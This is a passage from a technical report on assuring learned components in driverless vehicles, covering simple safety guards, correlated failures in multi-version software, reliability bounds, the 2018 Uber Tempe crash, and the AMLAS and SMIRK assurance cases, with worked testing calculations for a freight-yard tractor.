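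A car in traffic is much harder to guard. Emergency braking deals with obstacles ahead, but a study cited by Bloomfield and Rushby sorted 5.9 million accidents by human drivers into 37 categories. They also report American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Stopping on a motorway may itself be dangerous. A guard that handled more of these cases would have to recognise lanes, signals and other road users, and might need learned perception of its own.

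Developers can sometimes change the task to suit the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track so that it would not need sophisticated perception. The fence around the freight yard simplifies the tractor's task in the same way.

### Why not combine several unassured parts?

If no simple guard is available, makers might hope to get the same result from several unassured components. Suppose two components each fail once in a thousand demands, meaning occasions when the system has to act, such as when a person is standing in the tractor's way. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same demand only once in a million.

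Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this assumption on ordinary software. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

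Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than one per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates predicted only about 126 if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had separately made the same mistake. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one program tested only for an angle of zero, although an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line.

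Littlewood and Rushby explain that, in general, two components fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in a hundred is hard, and each component fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each then fails on one demand in a thousand. Even if their failures on the hard demands are independent, both fail together on one demand in ten thousand, a hundred times more often than the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

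The experiment used small programs for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that multiple versions are useless. When some advocates of the method attacked their work, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. Their finding is enough to show that independence shouldn't be assumed without evidence. For the most critical systems, Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates.

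Learned components probably have the same difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian under a driverless taxi, which then dragged the pedestrian several yards. They doubt any test set had included such a scene. Two networks with different designs could both misread it.

The question has become practical again for ordinary code too. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to generate many versions of a program now that language models make this easy. Versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

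### A bound that does not need independent failures

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities safely when one of the two parts is very simple. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was fault-free. The secondary system used hard-wired circuits and was so simple that it might have had no design faults at all.

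They call a part perfect if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it operates. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex part fails on a demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that the simple part is not perfect. For the tractor, the complex part is the learned driving system, which normally stops for people without help, and the simple part is the guard. The argument has three steps:

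1. The tractor hits someone only if the learned system fails and the guard fails as well. A perfect guard never fails, so the guard must be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect guard fails every time the learned system does. The probability of a collision is then at most the probability that the learned system fails and the guard is imperfect.
3. The guard's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. A failure of the learned system suggests that this demand was hard, but says nothing about whether the guard contains a flaw. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

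*P*(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

If the learned system fails once in a thousand demands and there is a one per cent chance that the guard is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. If the makers claim no reliability for the learned system, they must set *p*<sub>A</sub> to 1, and the bound is 10⁻². This bound is very pessimistic because it treats a guard with a single obscure flaw as if it never worked.

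The third step treats *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> as known, but assessors have to estimate them, and something that affects both parts, such as a misunderstood requirement, could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term for common causes and suggest 10⁻⁵ for it, a limit that British nuclear regulators also use. The total is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A better guard could at most halve this figure, because the common causes would still contribute 10⁻⁵.

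The makers can now compare this bound with their claim of one collision in ten million hours. If somebody is in the tractor's way once an hour, the bound allows one collision in 50,000 hours, which is 200 times the claimed rate. They could meet the claim by keeping people out of the way, so that the tractor encounters someone no more than once in 200 hours. Without credit for the learned system, the limit would be about once in 100,000 hours.

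Taking credit for the learned system therefore changes the result of the membership test. If the guard alone is good enough for the claim, the learned system stays outside the trusted base, whatever it does. If the claim also depends on the factor of 10⁻³, the learned system is inside, and its makers must provide evidence for that figure, though not for anything near one failure in ten million hours. About 3,000 demands without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence in it, provided that the tests reflect what the tractor meets in use. The makers would also lose some of the freedom that Winther and Fredriksen value, because a retrained network would need fresh evidence.

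*p*<sub>B</sub> is the least well-supported figure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly verified part, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in estimating such probabilities. Perfection is also the wrong measure for the guard's sensors, because even if a program responds flawlessly to every lidar reading, how well the readings reveal a person varies from case to case. If both the lidar and the cameras miss a person in dark clothing in heavy rain, the two parts can again fail together for the same reason. The makers have to count such cases among the common causes.

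### Dividing up integrity levels

Industry standards reach a similar result without calculating probabilities. They assign each function a level based on how much harm its failure could do, and the level determines how rigorously it must be developed. Aircraft software has levels from A, the strictest, to E. Littlewood and Rushby report that aviation guidelines let a Level A system consist of a Level C main part and a Level A monitor, and they see their bound as a possible mathematical justification for such rules.

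The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, grades safety requirements from level A to level D, the strictest. It allows engineers to divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, a procedure called decomposition. They can divide a level D requirement into two at level B, into one at C and one at A, or into one at D and one at QM (quality management), which requires only ordinary good practice. A learned planner with a guard would fit the last option, with the guard at D and the planner at QM. The engineers would still have to show that nothing the two share, such as a power supply or a sensor, could disable both.

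### The cost of false interventions

A guard can also cause accidents by acting when it shouldn't. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset after receiving readings that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. The readings were correct, but the monitor's designers had considered such readings implausible and treated them as a sign of a faulty data connection. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified, and that its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect.

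Adding a guard creates the risk of a wrong intervention even if the learned component never fails. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the makers need either very strong evidence that the guard won't intervene wrongly or a design in which a wrong intervention does little harm. A false stop in the yard may only delay a delivery, but it could also shift a heavy load or surprise the driver of a lorry behind.

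Frequent false stops can also reduce people's trust in the guard, as the 2017 edition of F3269 warned. After dozens of stops for drifting plastic sheets, the remote operator might restart the tractor without looking carefully. The makers could lower the guard's sensitivity, but it would then miss more people.

Nuclear power stations make emergency shutdowns rarer by adding a layer between normal control and shutdown. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it approaches the edge of normal operation, and an assured shutdown system acts only if both fail to keep the plant within safe limits. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for driverless cars. In their example, the main driving system classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency guard would detect an obstacle at the last moment and brake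 hard. A second learned system, used only for safety, could change lanes earlier as a precaution. This second system needs only modest assurance because it serves to make emergency stops rare, while the safety claim still depends on the guard.

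## Can a guard work without machine learning of its own?

Before a guard that prevents collisions overrides a command, it compares the command with a model of the vehicle's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the local model, and for a car it contains the road layout and the positions of other road users. The guard also needs a domain model, which describes behaviour such as how quickly the brakes work or how much grip tyres have on a wet road. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and check it. The local model is harder, because driverless vehicles often use trained networks to produce it from camera, radar and lidar data. If the guard relies on that model, the networks are part of the trusted base again, however simple the guard's own program is.

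### Where the guard gets its picture

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of arranging the system's parts. In their table, an action guard checks the main system's planned movements against a detailed picture of its surroundings. A backup guard is a cruder, conventionally engineered device, such as an emergency brake with its own sensors.

| Arrangement | Picture the guard uses | Assured parts | Can the whole be assured? |
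|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No guard | None | None | No |
| 2. Backup guard | Its own, made without machine learning | Backup guard | Yes |
| 3. Action guard | The main system's | None (engineers can verify the guard's program, but not its picture) | No |
| 4. Action guard and backup guard | The main system's for the action guard, its own for the backup guard | Backup guard | Yes |
| 5. Action guard with separate perception | A second picture from a different learned system | None | No |
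| 6. Action guard with merged perception | One picture merged from different learned systems | Picture and action guard, both weakly | Weakly |
| 7. Arrangement 6 with a backup guard | The merged picture for the action guard, its own for the backup guard | Backup guard, and the rest weakly | Yes |
| 8. Arrangement 7 with several backup guards | As in 7, with each backup guard suited to narrow conditions | Backup guards and the detector that chooses between them | Yes |

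Every arrangement with a "yes" includes a conventional backup guard, and the "yes" covers only hazards that the guard can detect and handle.

The third arrangement is less safe than it looks because the guard takes its list of obstacles from the learned detector. If the yard tractor's detector misses a worker in dark overalls and the planner commands full speed, the guard finds no obstacle listed in that lane and allows the command. The guard's program has worked as specified, so verifying it more rigorously would not help the worker. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published safety layers for driverless cars, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and REDriver, which checks planned routes against Chinese traffic law. Such layers can still catch a bad plan when their information about the surroundings is accurate.

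### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 kilometres an hour, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

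| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the lane beside the car's |
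| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Travels in the car's own lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. It also predicted movement from typical goals, expecting a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane and an unknown object to stay still. Uber had not set it up to expect pedestrians to cross the road away from crossings, although its own operators had reported meeting people who did so.

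At 1.5 seconds, the system still planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it recognised an emergency but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. By the end of the delay, braking within Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that case, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

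The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes, the last time from six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 kilometres an hour. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

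A guard that reacted to any object, whatever its type, would have avoided the classification problem. If it considered only objects already in the car's lane, it might still have braked too late. The pedestrian reached the lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 28 metres away, and the car needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit. Almost any reaction time would have used up the difference. Even late braking would have made the impact much slower, and might have given her time to walk clear.

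The car had a second system, Volvo's standard emergency braking, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 69 kilometres an hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was supposed to handle pedestrians. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the result. The same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

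This is good evidence for having a second, separate picture of the surroundings, but weaker evidence for a guard without machine learning, because Volvo's system also had to classify the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some emergency brakes use learned perception. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's braking switched on.

### Detecting obstacles by geometry

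Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, built a guard that detects obstacles without any learned component. They first limited the information it needs to an object's distance and the line on the road that the vehicle must not cross. The guard can avoid a collision without identifying the type of object. Overestimating the distance is dangerous, so that error needs a strict bound, whereas underestimating it only causes unnecessary braking.

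The guard uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which works on data from a lidar with dozens of lasers stacked vertically. The algorithm starts from a point on the ground, goes up each column of measurements, and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. The slope stays near zero along a level road, and the algorithm marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than ten degrees.

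Because the method is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. The result also gives the distance at which the algorithm always detects an obstacle of a given height. The makers can subtract any safety margin from that distance and use the tractor's stopping-distance formula to calculate the highest safe speed. In the simulated car, the limit for obstacles 0.75 metres high was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres an hour, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres.

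Bansal and colleagues first tested the algorithm on sensor data that the driverless-taxi company Waymo had recorded on real roads. In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles were far enough away for the algorithm to handle and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye and concluded that it had detected those too. In 153 cases the label was inaccurate, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into several boxes. If the cases were independent, no misses in 7,565 would suggest a miss rate below about one in 2,500. But the total includes the same objects in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that.

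They then simulated a car approaching another vehicle in its path, and deleted that vehicle from the learned system's output. The guarded car did as well as one that braked fully from the first moment when it was below the calculated speed limit, but collided more often above it. In these tests, the limit correctly marked where the guarantee ended.

The guarantee depends on conditions that a maker would have to include in the safety case. Smoke, dust, fog and rain can weaken the laser beams. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, so the speed limit must fall too. Very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces may not return a beam. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that filter out false alarms. It also covers only obstacles that are still or moving away, so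 it would exclude a pedestrian walking into the road.

The guard also depends on the learned system, because it brakes only for obstacles that the learned system has missed. In the paper's example, the guard brakes when a deer jumps in front of the car, but releases the brakes once the learned system detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues chose this rule because hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and their guard cannot determine when it is. The learned planner therefore remains inside the trusted base for the claim that the car never hits an obstacle. The same rule makes it doubtful that this guard would have helped in Tempe, although Bansal and colleagues list that crash among their reasons for building it. Uber's system had detected an object but misjudged what it was and where it was going. The tractor's guard avoids this dependence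 by braking regardless of what the learned system has detected, but it also makes more unnecessary stops.

### A second learned picture

If conventional sensing is too crude, makers can add a second learned system with different sensors, software or training data. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that combinations of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members. The second system could also have an easier job than the first. It could draw a generous box around every object, without having to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian or work out where a driver is looking.

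The two systems may still fail together, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby add that continued testing seems to keep turning up new unusual scenes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends diversity to reduce the trust placed in any one learned component, but says makers should base estimates of joint failure on experiments where possible.

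Experiments can support a modest claim about how often both systems miss the same person. If each system misses one person in a thousand, about 30,000 representative trials without a joint miss would show with 95 per cent confidence that joint misses occur less than once in 10,000. If the misses were independent, the joint rate would be one in a million, but showing that would take three million trials.

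Makers also have to combine the two pictures, because disagreements between separate pictures cause false alarms. Merging them can introduce new faults, as it did in Tempe, where the system prioritised one sensor and then another, which contributed to the changing classifications. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a design that uses its current picture to predict the next sensor readings and corrects the picture when the prediction fails. If a tracked car suddenly disappears, the system can infer that something undetected is hiding it, such as a white lorry against pale clouds. Bloomfield and Rushby still expect only weak assurance from this design.

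### Easier surroundings and narrower guards

Makers can also simplify the guard's task by limiting the vehicle's speed. A slower vehicle needs less warning, so a cruder picture of its surroundings may be enough. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 40 kilometres an hour. At Uber's old braking limit, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 29 metres from the 72 kilometres an hour Uber had allowed in Tempe.

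If an isolated track keeps people out altogether, as in the shuttle-bus example, the safety claim depends on the fence and on whoever controls the gate.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backup guards for vehicles that must work in varied surroundings, each designed for a narrow set of operating conditions. In dense traffic, a guard could use forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, another could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce speed instead of braking hard. Each could be simpler and cause fewer false alarms than a single guard for all conditions.

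A detector must then select which guard is in charge, and it becomes part of the trusted base. If it selected the traffic guard on a motorway, the car might brake too late. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough for conventional software, or for a learned component of credible quality, but they report no trial of the whole arrangement. In the freight yard, reflective posts at the entrance to the docks could trigger the guard to enforce a lower speed limit there.

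### Production cars with two driving systems

Some carmakers now combine a learned driver with conventional software. NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an AI system for the main driving task alongside what NVIDIA calls a classical safety stack. In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the CLA would be the first passenger car to use Alpamayo, a model that NVIDIA says takes in sensor data and operates the steering, brakes and accelerator. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes the same pairing in a car intended for future driverless taxis.

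NVIDIA says the classical stack adds redundancy and "safety guardrails", and its wider safety system keeps the vehicle within defined limits. It lists collision avoidance among the features of the combined product. In its announcement of the CLA, NVIDIA does not specify which hazards the classical stack covers by itself, or whether that stack has its own perception. Without those two facts, nobody can tell whether the car matches the second arrangement in the table, which can be assured, or the third, which can't.

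TechInformed (2026) reports Huang as saying that an evaluator in the car returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. If that confidence comes from the learned driver, a confident mistake would not trigger the switch. For example, the driver's confidence may stay high when it has missed a pedestrian.

In the CLA, the safety argument can also rely on a human driver, because NVIDIA offers the system as level 2 driver assistance, which requires the driver to supervise it throughout. A driverless taxi has no such driver, so its makers would need to state exactly what the second stack covers. They would also need to consider more than collisions, because San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services, and an emergency brake does not prevent that.

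### The load above the scan

The freight yard suits a conventional guard because it is fenced and flat, and vehicles there move slowly. The guard is still limited to what its sensor can detect. If the tractor's lidar scans a single horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the ground, the beam hits the shins of anyone standing in the way and the body of anyone lying there.

If a parked trailer carries steel bars that stick out 2 metres towards the tractor, well above the scan, the beam passes under the bars and measures the distance to the trailer's wheels. The guard brakes 8 metres from the wheels and would stop the tractor 1 metre short of them, but the tractor hits the bars first, at about 2.2 metres per second. The guard would miss a worker standing on a raised tail lift for the same reason.

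The cameras would probably show both the bars and the worker. If the makers count on the learned detector to find them, the detector becomes part of the trusted base for these cases, and the makers need evidence of how often it misses something. They could instead ban raised tail lifts and overhanging loads in the tractor's lanes, and the claim would then depend on the people who enforce the ban.

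A lidar with many stacked beams would keep the solution conventional. Bansal and colleagues extended their proof to obstacles that don't touch the ground. At 8 metres, beams one degree apart strike a vertical surface about 14 centimetres apart. At least two beams therefore always hit a surface 28 centimetres high or more, which is enough for the algorithm to mark an obstacle. A worker on a tail lift is tall enough, but a single protruding pipe could fall between two beams.

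If the makers use only the flat scanner, they must narrow the safety claim to keep every learned component outside the trusted base. The narrower claim covers people standing still in the tractor's path, at least 8 metres ahead, if their bodies cross the scan plane and the air is clear enough for the lidar. The limit of one collision in ten million hours can apply only to these people.

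## What must be shown about a learned component that safety does depend on?

If the makers of the yard tractor keep the flat scanner but still want to protect a worker on a raised tail lift, they need evidence that the learned detector will find the worker. People who favour assuring learned components directly argue that makers often need this kind of evidence. A car that must obey stop signs has to recognise them, and no simple sensor can tell when it has missed one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a hospital system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. A guard could reject extreme doses, but it would have to be about as good as the system it guards to notice that an ordinary dose is wrong for a particular patient.

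Crude interventions can also do harm. A car that stops for a sign that isn't there may cause a rear-end collision. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer guards, accept that makers need both approaches where a guard relies on learned perception.

### AMLAS, a method in six stages

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for assuring a learned component. Developers follow it while they build the component, and each stage adds a claim and its evidence to the safety case.

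| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in the stated environment | Descriptions of the system, the component and the environment, with the results of the hazard analysis |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model capture those safety requirements | Expert reviews or simulations |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to train and test the model | Reasons for the data requirements, and checks that the data meet them |
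| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained the model suitably | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in its development | Independent tests and, where possible, mathematical proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its requirements inside the finished system and throughout its service | Tests on the final hardware, a log of assumptions, and monitoring |

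Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with the stop-sign car. To set the scope, they suggest working out how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs in that distance gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches, so the car can miss it in some frames and still stop. After also considering speed and braking, they require the detector to find a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. It must also report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

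The 95 per cent figure is reassuring only if the misses are scattered. If they were independent, the detector would miss a sign in ten consecutive frames about once in ten trillion times. But if a branch half hides the sign, the detector might miss it in every frame, so the makers also need a limit on consecutive misses.

In the second stage, the developers turn these requirements into something they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes the model draws around objects. They require a score of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. The developers must still show that a model with this score meets all three original requirements, because a model can have a good average and still do poorly on one of them.

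The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany and include too little heavy rain, so the developers remove signs that British roads don't have and add artificial rain. They then train many candidate models, choose one that balances misses against false detections, and record their reasons.

Verification has to be independent of development. The testers choose hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. For some networks, they can also prove that the answer for a given image will not change as long as the simulated fog stays within a certain limit. Such a proof applies only to the images tested, and Paterson and colleagues report that the techniques don't yet scale to the networks many industries use.

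Deployment can change the model. For example, a car's computer may store the network's weights less precisely than the developers' machines did, so the testers must repeat their tests on the car's computer. Monitoring after deployment can reveal hazards that nobody expected. When clinicians began to use an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, they found that it could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

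AMLAS assumes that the system's engineers have already found the right safety requirements. It leaves some questions open, including how to define precise measures for the model's requirements and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds. Work on AMLAS has so far concentrated on networks trained on labelled examples, not on large language models.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS independently of its creators and published the whole safety case, with the code and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. It works as follows:

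1. A radar reports an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. A second network compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar.
4. A few programmed rules check that the result is plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the object passes every check, the car brakes with full force.

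Borg and colleagues call the third and fourth steps a safety cage. It can only prevent braking, whereas the tractor's guard can force the vehicle to stop. They included the cage because they consider braking for no reason a serious hazard. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but has almost no chance of counteracting a sudden emergency stop.

One safety case covered only very narrow operating conditions. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The case still needed 34 items of evidence.

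Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images. The pedestrians in these images were a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data.

| Measure | Required | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
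| False detections per 100 images within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the safety cage. The cage reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but also increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

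Of the 2,762 extra misses the cage added over all distances, 2,546 involved the construction worker. The men in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the second network may have treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. The overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent does not show this weakness, which would matter a great deal in a freight yard.

The rate per image may also understate the danger, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it continues to do so whatever later images show. A single wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking for the whole encounter.

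Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table contradicts this. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences, but they apply a limit of 3 per cent in their results. The complete system has two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of sequences, so it meets only the looser limit.

They also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres or less from the car, and one collision was at almost full speed. SMIRK also passed 25 randomly varied versions of these tests. If the 50 tests were independent and representative, we could be 95 per cent confident only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6 per cent of encounters.

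Borg and colleagues report several gaps. The second network was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The system found only 78 per cent of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and nothing unexpected could appear because the researchers had scripted every scene. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

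Meeting SMIRK's 93 per cent threshold does not show how often the car would hit somebody, because Borg and colleagues did not calculate the threshold from a tolerable number of collisions. They took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed that SMIRK could meet it.

### Deriving the tractor's requirement

Suppose that the tractor's makers settle for a weaker claim than before and tolerate one collision in a million hours, or 10⁻⁶ an hour. Someone is in the tractor's way twice an hour. If the learned detector is the only protection and every miss causes a collision, the proportion of encounters in which it may miss the person is

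10⁻⁶ ÷ 2 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million.

Now suppose that the tractor also has a guard that fails once in 1,000 demands, and that its failures are independent of the detector's. A collision requires both to fail, so the detector may miss

5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000.

The makers can use this limit to decide how much testing they need. If the detector misses a proportion *p* of people, the chance that it has no misses in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so the makers need about 3/*p* encounters without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than *p*.

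| What the detector has to do | Highest tolerable miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss | Time at two encounters an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect people alone | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 million | About 340 years |
| Work with an independent guard | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,000 | About four months |

The scope of the claim therefore changes the amount of evidence needed by a factor of a thousand. Staging the encounters with dummies would save time, provided the dummies, their clothing and the weather represented what the tractor meets in use. Even one miss would leave the makers without enough evidence, because a test plan that allows for a single miss needs about 9,500 encounters. The makers would need ten times as many encounters in each row to support the original claim of one collision in ten million hours.

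The second row depends heavily on the guard and the detector failing independently. If heavy rain impairs both, so that the guard fails in one in 20 of the encounters that the detector misses, the detector can miss at most one person in 100,000. The makers then need 300,000 encounters to show that it meets this limit.

These limits apply to encounters, not images. For each encounter, the makers must define when a detection comes too late to help. The tractor needs 7 metres to stop for a person standing still, so a first detection at 5 metres counts as a miss under the claim.

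### Why testing runs out

By the same rule, it would take three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets aviation's tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. Any important change to the software could make much of that evidence irrelevant.

Simulators can produce test hours faster, but only testing in real conditions can show whether the simulator includes everything that matters. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the difference between simulated and real data as one cause of lower performance after deployment. For example, the scenes in SMIRK are scripted, so a billion hours of them would reveal nothing about a pedestrian carrying a ladder unless someone had included one in the script.

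Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate how much prior confidence in a system reduces the testing it needs. It starts from one judgement made before testing and assumes the worst about everything else. For example, the makers of an ordinary program might be 90 per cent sure that it has no dangerous faults, and then observe *n* demands without a failure.

1. If the program has faults that make it fail often, the tests would probably have exposed them. If its faults cause failures extremely rarely, they do little harm. The worst case lies in between, at about one failure in *n* demands.
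2. A program that fails at this rate has about a 37 per cent chance of passing all *n* tests.
3. The probability that the program is faulty was 0.1 before the tests. After them, it is (0.1 × 0.37) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37), or about 0.039.
4. The chance of a failure on the next demand is therefore at most about 0.039/*n*.

The makers could reduce this chance to 5 × 10⁻⁷ with about 79,000 demands. They would have needed about two million if they had started by treating all failure rates as equally likely. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, prior confidence of 90 per cent reduces the testing needed to 39 million hours. Prior confidence of 99.9 per cent reduces it to about 370,000 hours, which a hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day could complete in about a year.

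This calculation helps much less with a learned detector, because nobody can seriously believe it is free of faults. SMIRK missed pedestrians even in ideal simulated weather, and the National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect.

The makers could instead say that they are 90 per cent sure the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. This judgement can't support a stricter claim, however many tests follow, because the conservative calculation has to allow for a true rate just below one in 1,000. Prior confidence helps only if it is in a rate at least as low as the one the makers want to claim.

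That confidence is hard to justify for a learned component. Unless engineers can find reasons for confidence inside the network, they have to rely on how its makers developed it and on its training examples. The National Academies point out that makers cannot check before deployment whether the training data vary in all the ways that will matter.

### Does following a process prove anything?

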